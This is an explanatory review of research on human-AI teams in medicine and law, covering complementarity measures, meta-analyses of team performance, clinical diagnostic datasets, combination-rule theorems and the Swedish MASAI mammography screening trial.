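# Human-AI teams in high-stakes decisions: evidence from clinics, operating rooms and courts

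## What people and machines each do badly, and what it means to complement each other

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and an AI system that contribute to the same decision. A radiologist may read a scan alongside software that marks suspicious areas, and a judge may see a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. In most such teams, the person makes the final decision and is responsible for the result. Much of the argument for these teams depends on the hope that people and machines will make up for each other's weaknesses. Psychologists and engineers have studied whether they do since the early years of air traffic control, and researchers who test AI in hospitals and courts still use many of their ideas.

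### Human limits and human strengths

People can hold only a few things in working memory at once. The heart surgeon Zenati (2023) explains in *AI Coach / AI for Decision Making in Surgery* that surgeons keep the current series of steps there during an operation, and that an interrupting question or alarm can erase them. His laboratory also recorded what looks like overload in one heart operation. Before an error with protamine, the drug that reverses the blood thinner given during bypass, a stress measure from the anaesthesiologist's heartbeat stood at 37, when normal is below 2.5. After the error, the workload of all three monitored team members rose together. This was a single operation, and heart rhythm is an indirect measure of mental load, so the recording is consistent with overload causing the error but doesn't prove it.

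Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, falls with time even in a rested person. An anaesthetist three hours into an uneventful operation may notice a slow drop in oxygen later than she would have in the first ten minutes. Fatigue builds up over a shift and affects active work as well. A doctor at the end of a night on call may misplace the decimal point in a dose he would have calculated correctly at noon. People also anchor, which means that the first opinion they see pulls their own judgment towards it. An emergency physician who reads "migraine" in the triage note may fit the symptoms to migraine and ask too little about stroke. A machine's answer can also become an anchor when it appears on the screen first.

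Despite these limits, people have tacit knowledge, which is skill or understanding that they use but cannot fully put into words or records. Zenati's example is the nurse who coordinates a labour ward. She has to plan around births that progress unpredictably and tasks with both an earliest and a latest possible time. Experts like her find it easier to demonstrate their know-how than to explain it, so researchers have tried to train programs on demonstrations instead of rules. However, experts take shortcuts and differ from one another, and a program that copies them copies the shortcuts too. Even so, machines can learn some tacit knowledge this way.

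People also read situations and know what others in the room expect. A ward nurse may see that a patient who chatted yesterday now answers in single words, before any vital sign has changed. A physician may remember that a frail patient agreed to surgery on the understanding that nobody would keep her on a ventilator afterwards. Within a team, such expectations form a shared mental model, a common understanding of the situation, the plan and who does what. A surgeon and an anaesthetist who share a good model can take a patient off the heart-lung machine with few words. Zenati and his collaborators are developing a program that tries to detect when team members' mental models have diverged in the operating room.

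### Machine memory and machine context

Language models can invent or omit facts, although people often picture machines as having perfect recall and no sense of context. Perfect recall does describe a database, where a query for yesterday's potassium value returns the number that somebody entered, typing errors included. Training a language model adjusts a very large set of numerical parameters to predict the next piece of text, and the model answers by producing likely text piece by piece. It doesn't look anything up unless developers connect it to a record, so it can produce a drug interaction that no source contains. Even with the patient's chart in its input, it can leave a penicillin allergy out of the summary.

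Omissions are the harder of these errors to catch because the reader must already know what is missing. Fluent wording adds to the difficulty because, according to *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026), users may treat it as evidence that the content is correct.

The second half of the popular picture is also out of date. Older diagnostic models took a fixed kind of input. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that reaches a diagnosis from the pixels of an X-ray, while the radiologist can also talk to the patient and open the medical record. A current language model can take in the record too, including letters and often images, but it cannot use information that isn't entered. If a nurse notices that a patient has stopped chatting, her impression is not in the chart until she writes it down. The paper adds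 that some information stays undigitised for technical or economic reasons. Machines can also use information that people lack, as in the paper's example of a driving assistant that works from laser measurements no driver can see.

In a broken-leg case, a person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm does not take into account. The name comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema and an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg. In a hospital, the fact might be that the relative who was going to look after a patient at home has fallen ill. People who know such a fact may still use it badly. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) tested prompts that asked people to think about what a model could not see. The prompts changed how people combined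 the model's output with their own information, but the effects on accuracy were far less simple than expected. People who look for decisive facts that the model lacks may also treat some facts as decisive when they are not.

### Fitts's list and its critics

The idea of giving people and machines the work each does best goes back to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), in which the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues tried to forecast what people would still do in future air traffic control. Their answer included a list of eleven abilities, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively, exercising judgment, and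 storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, performing repetitive tasks, deduction and computation, doing many things at once, and holding information briefly and then erasing it.

In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues listed long-term recall, now a well-known strength of computers, among the things humans did better than machines. They also listed induction, the drawing of general rules from examples, which is what machine learning does. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, but later engineers often took the list as a rule for automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the operator. The list was nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

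The original report was more cautious than the rule. It described watching over an automatic control system as one of the worst jobs to give someone who has to stay alert, and proposed as a working principle that machines should monitor people instead. It also warned that pilots who lean on the autopilot may lose skill in manual flying. Losing an ability after relying on a machine for the task is now called deskilling.

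Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can worsen the problems with the human operator that it was supposed to remove. The designer automates what is easy to automate and leaves the rest to the operator, often without much support. The operator must then supervise a system that the designer installed because it was more reliable than the operator.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, went further and rejected the list as a method. They argued that a list of strengths treats person and machine as interchangeable parts, as if a task could move from one to the other without changing anything else. In their view, automation transforms the human's work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so designers would do better to ask how to make the two "get along together". A 1996 operating-room study by Cook and Woods, retold in Hollnagel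 and Dekker's *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), illustrates this. New monitors for patients on the heart-lung machine were meant to help anaesthetic teams follow blood pressure. They took over part of the measuring but also created new setup work. To get a usable display before each procedure, technicians had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors, assign the channels to a particular window and call that window up. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen.

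De Winter and Dodou defend the list, arguing that it tells an engineer whether to automate a given function and that theories of partnership do not. They also argue that it describes fairly well how designers have divided the work in aviation and elsewhere. Fitts himself, though, called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. De Winter and Dodou are right that a comparison of strengths can suggest which tasks to hand over to the machine. But only measuring the person and machine together can show how well the person does the remaining work, and the critics' examples give good reason to expect surprises.

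### Counting complementarity and augmentation

A human-AI team shows complementarity, which some papers call synergy, when it performs better than either the human or the AI alone. It shows augmentation, a weaker result, when it performs better than the human alone. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate complementarity with an invented set of 25 cases, in which the human alone gets 15 wrong, the AI alone gets 13 wrong, and the team gets 9 wrong. If the team had gotten 14 wrong, it would have shown only augmentation, because the AI alone would have made fewer errors.

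The same example shows where the gain comes from.

| Who is right when working alone | Cases | Team is right in |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, with or without the person | 12 | 10 |
| Only the person | 8 | 3 |
| Neither | 5 | 3 |
| All cases | 25 | 16 |

The team correctly answered three of the eight cases that only the person could solve. It also solved three that both had got wrong. This can happen when a radiologist's knowledge of the patient's history and a region that a model marked on the scan together point to a diagnosis neither had proposed. But the team got two cases wrong that the AI had right. Someone who always picked the better of the two individual answers would have made only 5 errors. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses that result as its standard, which the team fails with 9 errors. The usual definition requires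 only that the team beat its better member over the whole set of cases.

Even the usual standard, that a team should outperform its better member, is hard to meet. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which the average team outperformed the human alone but not its better member. The standard is also narrow. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that complementarity can be established only after the correct answers are known, so it can't guide a doctor treating a current patient. Two poor predictors can meet the standard by performing slightly better together than the better one does alone. The definition also ignores resources such as the clinician's time, so one more correct diagnosis in a thousand counts the same whether it takes ten seconds per case or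 ten minutes.

### Different information, different capabilities

A second opinion is useful only if the person and the machine sometimes give different answers. Hemmer and colleagues trace useful differences to two sources. The person and the machine may have different information, as when a radiologist has spoken to the patient, or they may differ in how they can process the same information. A model can detect tiny variations in an image and draw on a huge number of earlier cases, while a person can learn from a few examples and apply a general understanding of how the world works.

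They tested the first source with house prices. An algorithm (a random forest, which averages many decision trees) estimated the prices of 15 houses from the street, city, size and number of rooms, and was off by $163,080 on average. Participants made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then gave a final figure. Half of them also saw a photograph of the house, which the algorithm never received. Without the photograph, the final figures were off by $160,095, statistically no better than the algorithm alone. With it, the error fell to $148,009, although these participants had been off by $200,510 on their own. This is complementarity, because the participants were less accurate than the algorithm but improved on its estimates by using information it lacked.

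In the same data, when a participant's own estimate was better than the algorithm's, the final figure captured only 45% of the available improvement. On other houses, participants moved the algorithm's estimate further from the true price, adding a net $12,789 of error per house. The benefit of seeing the photograph still outweighed the harm from these adjustments.

For the second source, the researchers had people and a neural network classify distorted pictures of everyday objects. They trained one version of the network in the ordinary way and added human answers to the training of the other, so that it would learn to do well on pictures that people found difficult. Both versions misclassified 27% of the 15 test pictures, and people alone misclassified about 30%. The team's error was 25% with the ordinary version and 15% with the other. A machine of the same accuracy thus helped the team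 far more when it made errors on different pictures than people did. However, the researchers had chosen the 15 pictures so that both versions scored the same. Over the full test set, the specially trained version was less accurate, with 34% errors against 27%. The participants in both experiments were recruited online and had no professional training for the task, so little can be inferred about clinicians from the size of these gains.

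*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes two thresholds of machine quality. Above the lower one, the machine's help outweighs the harm people do by misusing it, and above the upper one, the machine does better by itself. Complementarity is possible only between the two, and this range narrows as the person's and machine's information overlaps more. With little overlap, the lower threshold disappears and even a weak machine helps. Real models do not reliably differ from people in ways that allow complementarity. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), current models failed to meet the mathematical conditions for it across several forecasting benchmarks, and prompts meant to make their errors differ more from human errors had little effect.

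### Ways to divide the work

Fitts and his colleagues described a range of arrangements, from fully automatic control to human control aided by better displays and computers. Clinical systems fall between these extremes.

In the advice arrangement, the machine offers a diagnosis or a risk score and the person decides. The person may tend to accept the machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias) or to reject it even when it is right (algorithm aversion). In the table above, automation bias would make the team fail on cases that only the person can solve, and algorithm aversion would make it fail on cases that only the AI can solve. Reducing one may increase the other, since a clinician who has heard many warnings about the machine's errors may start to dismiss its good advice.

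In a second check, the physician reads the scan and commits to an answer, the machine reads it independently, and a disagreement triggers another look. This protects the first reading from anchoring. It doesn't catch mistakes that both make, because they produce no disagreement, and somebody still has to settle the disagreements that do occur. The roles can also be reversed, so that the person checks the machine's reading.

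Deferral is a rule that sends each case either to the machine or to a person, instead of having both judge it. A program might clear the scans it classifies with high confidence and pass the rest to a radiologist, which saves the radiologist's time. Ferrario describes systems in which the model and the rule are trained together, so that the rule can also choose among several human experts. In the 25-case example, even a perfect rule would leave 5 errors, because deferral never produces an answer that neither member had. The simulations in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) indicate that whether deferral or combining both judgments works better depends partly on how much the two members' information overlaps.

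The person or machine assigning cases must also know which team member should handle each one. Psychologists call this transactive memory, a team's knowledge of what each member, human or machine, knows. People are not especially good at this when they delegate, and the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) lists poor assessment of oneself and of the task among the obstacles.

Under machine action with supervision, the machine carries out the task while a person watches and can step in. For example, a pump might adjust a drug infusion based on the patient's blood pressure while the anaesthetist looks on. Fitts and his colleagues advised against giving people this kind of monitoring job, and better engineering does not make it easier. Zenati cites the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who observed that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice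 critical information and be able to take over. An alarm can bring the anaesthetist's attention back to the pump, but she still won't know what she missed in the minutes before. Fitts and his colleagues thought that no one could decide well in an emergency without an adequate picture of what led up to it.

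## When a human-AI pair beats both of its members

The house-price study showed that complementarity is possible, but a single experiment can't show how common it is. For *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected experiments that had measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, they kept 74, which reported the 106 experiments mentioned earlier. Many experiments tested several kinds of assistance or scored performance in several ways, so the analysis contains 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay.

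Accuracy on bird photographs and errors in a medical diagnosis have no common unit. The researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

g = J × (team average − comparison average) / standard deviation

The factor J is slightly below 1 and corrects for how small samples tend to exaggerate differences. If doctors' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means the teams scored about 5 points higher. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

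On average, the teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of their two members (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the doctors' test, these effects would put the teams 6.4 points above the unaided doctors but 2.3 points below whichever member did better alone. The teams thus showed augmentation without complementarity, and others have since used this result to argue for letting the AI decide by itself.

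About 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better member came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or court. Selective publication probably doesn't explain the negative result, since journals and researchers would be more likely to favour successful teams. The average gain of 0.64 over the human alone is less secure because smaller studies reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results remain unpublished.

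### The stronger member

The result depended largely on whether the human or the AI was better alone. Teams beat both members when the human was stronger (g = 0.46 relative to the human alone), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Even then, teams did much better than people working alone (g = 0.74).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people from the same participant pool used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

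In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is right or wrong. The results for the birds and the hotel reviews fit this explanation, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, as in most diagnosis and bail decisions, the teams fell short of the better member by 0.27. When people produced text or images, the teams beat the better member by 0.19, although with only 34 effect sizes this gain could be chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no measurable difference on average. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was positive (0.22), but there were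 too few of them to distinguish it from zero.

Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure for high-stakes work. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a rare error can be extremely harmful. A hospital might reasonably keep a radiologist who slightly lowers overall accuracy if she catches the few mistakes that would kill a patient. Most experiments in the analysis counted every error equally, so they could not detect this benefit.

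### Newer models and clinical studies

The meta-analysis mostly covers older systems such as image classifiers and risk scores, because its search period ended only seven months after ChatGPT's release. The shortfall may have been shrinking, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

Later evidence has not supported that hint. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using language-model agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026, the agents had gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The teams beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of their better member by 0.35. The estimate of the shortfall rests on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most studies of generative AI never tested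 the model by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The shortfall has persisted with generative AI, but these results don't show that it has grown, because the confidence interval overlaps the earlier one. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work, though this comes from an exploratory comparison between studies that also differed in other ways.

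*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 clinical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 121 reported positive results. A positive result could mean better accuracy, faster work or greater acceptance by staff, usually compared with clinicians working without AI. Of the 88 studies of diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of those also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 could not show whether the pair beat both of its members. Few studies followed the consequences for patients. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions, four measured outcomes such as asthma attacks or deaths. Strong and colleagues warn against treating the share of positive studies as an estimate of how well the teams work.

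A narrower review by Liu and colleagues, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), covered 52 clinical studies. According to Strong and colleagues' summary, AI could improve clinicians' performance, but full complementarity was uncommon and the effects varied with the clinicians' expertise and how they worked with the AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that, in the same review, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other in sequence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone in the studies that tested both.

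### Eight patterns of right and wrong

These averages show that teams often fall short of their better member, but not where they make their mistakes. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, offer a way to count those mistakes. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which the person answers first, sees the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Each pattern can be written as a three-digit code, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order person, AI, final decision.

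The table gives the counts for two of their seven clinical datasets. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated AI. In the other, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions of the colon and rectum in 504 video clips with a real AI tool.

| Code | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 | 6,464 |
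| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | Only the doctor was right, and kept that answer | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | Only the doctor was right, but switched to the AI's answer | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | Only the AI was right, and the doctor switched to its answer | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | Only the AI was right, but the doctor kept the wrong answer | 238 | 251 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 1 | 245 |
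| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 | 1,126 |
| | All decisions | 1,548 | 10,580 |

Automation bias can make a person who was right at first switch to the AI's wrong answer (pattern 100). With algorithm aversion, a person who was wrong at first rejects the AI's correct answer (pattern 010). Anchoring on one's own first answer also produces pattern 010, so counting those cases can't distinguish it from algorithm aversion.

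Campagner and colleagues define two conditions on these patterns. Human correction holds when the AI is wrong more often than right among the final decisions that side with the human against the AI, so 101 is more frequent than 010. Algorithmic correction holds when the human is wrong more often than right among the final decisions that side with the AI against the human, so 011 is more frequent than 100. They also define agreement, which holds when the final decision always matches any answer the human and the AI share, so 110 and 001 never occur. By their Theorem 1, a team with agreement shows complementarity if and only if both human correction and algorithmic correction hold.

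The proof takes little more than subtraction. The team is right in patterns 111, 101, 011 and 001, and the AI is right in 111, 110, 011 and 010. Subtracting the AI's total from the team's removes the patterns that they share:

team − AI = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

The same steps for the human give:

team − human = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110)

Under agreement, the last bracket in each line is zero. The team then beats the AI exactly when 101 exceeds 010 (human correction) and beats the human exactly when 011 exceeds 100 (algorithmic correction). Campagner and colleagues later drop the agreement requirement in Theorem 4, which amounts to the two full equations.

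In the knee MRI data, the radiologists kept a correct answer against a wrong AI 202 times and a wrong answer against a correct AI 238 times. Human correction therefore failed, with a net loss of 36 correct decisions. The radiologists also changed 11 correct answers that the AI shared and corrected one shared mistake, for a net loss of 10 more. The team thus made 1,196 correct decisions, 46 fewer than the AI alone. It still beat the radiologists alone, who made 1,181, because they switched to the AI's answer rightly 46 times and wrongly only 21 times.

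In 954 cases the endoscopists kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and in only 251 they kept a wrong answer when the AI was correct. They switched to the AI's answer correctly in 827 cases and incorrectly in 540. Both conditions held, and the team made 8,490 correct decisions, compared with 8,131 for the endoscopists alone and 7,715 for the AI alone. Some of this gain may come from thinking about each clip again. In 245 cases the endoscopists corrected a wrong answer that the AI had confirmed, which its advice can hardly explain. A control group that reconsidered the clips without AI would have separated the two effects.

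### What the counts explain

In all seven datasets, the doctor answered before seeing the AI's output. The percentages below show how often each answer was right.

| Dataset | AI | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 59 | 70 | 66 |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel, endoscopy videos | simulated | 73 | 83 | 78 |
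| Inflammation of the small bowel, capsule endoscopy | simulated | 78 | 81 | 80 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | simulated | 83 | 80 | 84 |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | real | 79 | 78 | 88 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy videos | real | 77 | 73 | 80 |

The team beat both members only in the three datasets where the doctors were better than the AI, which matches the split in the meta-analysis. But seven datasets are a small sample, and five used a simulated AI instead of a working product. The decision totals for the MRI, ECG and X-ray sets also don't match the stated numbers of readers and cases. For example, 12 radiologists reading 120 lesions would make 1,440 decisions, not 1,548. The X-ray result is the most impressive but the least certain, because it comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

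Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, and they warn against relying on it too much. Their own counts suggest instead that the doctors relied on it too little. In all four failures, when only the AI was right, the doctors kept their wrong answer more often than they switched. The radiologists reading knee scans kept a wrong answer in 238 of 284 such cases, but gave up a correct one in only 21 of the 223 cases where only they were right.

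The counts also show why a stronger AI makes complementarity harder when the doctor has the last word. There are then more cases in which only the AI is right than cases in which only the doctor is right. In the MRI data, only the AI was right in 284 cases and only the radiologist in 223, so a radiologist who never changed her mind would fail human correction. To beat the AI, she has to give way often, and mostly in the right cases. A doctor who is stronger than the AI is already ahead of it before she changes any answers. The doctors judging ulcerative colitis were stubborn too, keeping 345 wrong answers when the AI was correct and giving up only 174, but they had enough correct answers of their own for the team to come out ahead.

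This affects which remedies could help. Campagner and colleagues recommend showing users examples of AI errors, and mention interfaces that slow people down by making them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. But committing first may anchor doctors on their own opinion instead of the AI's. The radiologists had already committed first, and examples of AI errors might have made them even more stubborn. The same examples might have helped the endoscopists, who gave up 540 correct answers.

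So the conditions are useful for diagnosing a team that has failed. We can't use them to predict whether a new team will succeed because they, like complementarity, can be checked only afterwards. A prediction would require estimating in advance how often the doctors will defer to the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. The seven datasets also can't confirm or refute Theorem 1, because it is true by arithmetic.

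### No free lunch

If people settle disagreements with a model badly, a formula might settle them better. A hospital could average the doctor's and the model's probabilities, or use the more confident of the two. But Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such formula is safe in every setting, even if both sets of probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

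The theorem by Peng and colleagues assumes that each member is calibrated, meaning that among patients to whom a doctor gives a 60% chance of disease, 60% have it. A combination rule turns the members' probabilities into a yes or a no, and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities. They call a rule reliable if, in every situation, it does at least as well as the less accurate member, which is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. They proved that the only reliable rules follow the same member every time, except possibly when another member is completely certain.

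An invented group of 200 patients shows how a sensible rule can go wrong.

| Doctor's estimate | Model's estimate | Patients | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 70 | 30 |
| 60% | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 30% | 70 | 0 |

Both the doctor and the model are calibrated. Each gives 100 patients a 60% chance of being ill, and 60 of those patients are ill. Each gives the other 100 a 30% chance, and 30 of those are ill. If either one alone diagnoses everyone above 50% as ill, it is right about 130 patients. The two estimates differ for 60 patients, all of whom are ill. Averaging gives these patients 45% and so declares them healthy, which makes the combined diagnosis right for only 100 patients. Following the more confident member fails in the same way, because 30% is further from 50% than 60% is.

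Each member's own record shows how reliable its estimates are overall, but not how reliable they are when the other member disagrees. A hospital that had recorded both estimates and the outcomes for earlier patients could learn to treat every disagreement as a sign of illness, and could also learn that most patients with two estimates of 60% are healthy. It would then judge 170 of the 200 patients correctly.

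Peng and colleagues identify such joint records as one way around the theorem. Some deferral systems use these records to learn which member to trust. Another way around it is independence, as in a jury whose members reach their views separately, but nobody can generally guarantee that a doctor and a model err independently. The exception for certainty allows a simpler arrangement, in which one member decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Tennis officials use something like it when an automated system calls the lines. A nurse who knows that a patient has already received a drug might play the same role. The exception covers only a member who is never wrong when certain, though, so an estimate of 95% isn't enough.

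The theorem shows that averaging isn't guaranteed to work, but it may still work well in a particular clinic. The clinic has to check its own results to find out.

### How far errors overlap

In the experiment with distorted pictures, the machine helped more when its errors fell on different pictures from the person's. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure such overlap with the error correlation, written ρ. It is 0 when one member's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 when both fail on exactly the same cases. If both members have the same error rate e, then:

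share of cases on which they disagree = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

Suppose a doctor and a model are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), they disagree on 32% of cases, and someone who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would be right 96% of the time. That ceiling falls to 88% at ρ = 0.5, where they disagree on 16% of cases. At ρ = 0.8, they disagree on about 6%, and the ceiling is about 83%, only about 3 points above what either achieves alone.

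In practice, no one can always tell which member is right, so no method of choosing between their answers is correct every time at least one of them is. Guo and colleagues argue that when the members' errors are correlated above a certain level, no rule that uses only their two answers and their confidence can beat the better member. They reason that when two such members disagree, both are usually close to guessing, so their confidence gives little information about which one is right. This limit does not apply to discussions in which the two arrive at a new answer.

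A hospital shouldn't use the paper's correlation threshold to decide whether a team can work. For two equally accurate members, the formula gives a threshold roughly equal to their accuracy only when that accuracy is close to 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. The paper nevertheless applies this approximation to members who are right 80% of the time and gives a threshold of 0.8. It also states that more accurate members need a lower correlation, but a threshold equal to accuracy would rise with accuracy.

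The general idea has better support. Guo and colleagues combined the separate answers of people and image classifiers in 4,000 pairings on a 16-category task. Pairs below the predicted threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points, while those above it gained 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. The gains were also larger when one member's confidence was a much better guide to its accuracy than the other's. A formula made the final choice in these tests, so they measure what a pair could achieve, not how a person reacts to advice.

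The two clinical datasets show how large that omission can be. Calculated from the counts above, the error correlation was about 0.04 for knee MRI and 0.36 for colorectal endoscopy. The low knee MRI figure may be an artefact of the simulation, if the simulated AI's errors had little to do with what makes a knee scan hard to read. With less overlap in their errors, the radiologists and their AI could have corrected far more of each other's mistakes. Choosing the correct answer whenever either member had it would have given 95% accuracy on the knee scans and 87% on the colorectal clips. But the radiologists reached only 77%, while the endoscopists reached 80%. When only the AI was right, the radiologists switched to its answer 16% of the time and the endoscopists 77% of the time.

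## Reading scans: sharing out the cases or advising the radiologist

A hospital can use an AI to advise its radiologists or to decide how much human attention each scan gets. The radiologists reading knee scans seldom took the AI's advice, even when it was right. Researchers have tried both uses on a large scale. In a Swedish trial, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, a breast X-ray. In an experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists saw a model's predictions and were free to ignore them.

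### How MASAI divided the reading

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. Almost all the women are healthy, so most of this effort goes into normal scans. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read.

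*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the procedure. A commercial program, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The second reader could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. The program also flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

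The radiologists saw the score in their list of waiting scans and again on the screen with the images. For scores of 8 to 10, the program could mark suspicious areas and give each area its own score. The radiologists looked through the images without these marks before switching the marks on. They then cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the scan to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. The program never cleared or recalled anyone by itself.

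The table shows how the cancers were distributed across the scores among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The program failed to score 306 of them, and their scans went through the usual double reading.

| Risk score | Radiologists | What they saw | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | The score, then marks | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | The score, then marks, with a flag on the riskiest 1% | 2,875 | 208 |

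MASAI therefore used the same AI score both to allocate readers and to advise them. Radiologists first read the scans without the AI's marks, which gave them some protection from anchoring on those marks. But they saw the score from the start, and Lång and colleagues wanted it to influence the reading. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was rare among the scans in front of them, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was common.

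Over the whole trial, the program placed 655 scans in the riskiest group. The radiologists were told to recall nearly all of the women in this group but recalled only 38.9% of them.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found at screening and how many readings it took. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

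| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

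The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, including those at the joint meetings. Nobody timed the radiologists, but at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the difference is about 970 hours of work.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the 12% as an established reduction, which the data do not support. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. That is useful in itself for a programme that had removed the second reader from more than nine scans in ten.

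Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards (the interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other). Random assignment makes it likely that the two groups started with similar numbers of cancers, so most of the additional cancers behind the rise in sensitivity would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years under ordinary screening. Finding them early helps women whose tumours would have spread, but harms those whose tumours would never have troubled them, because they get treatment they didn't need.

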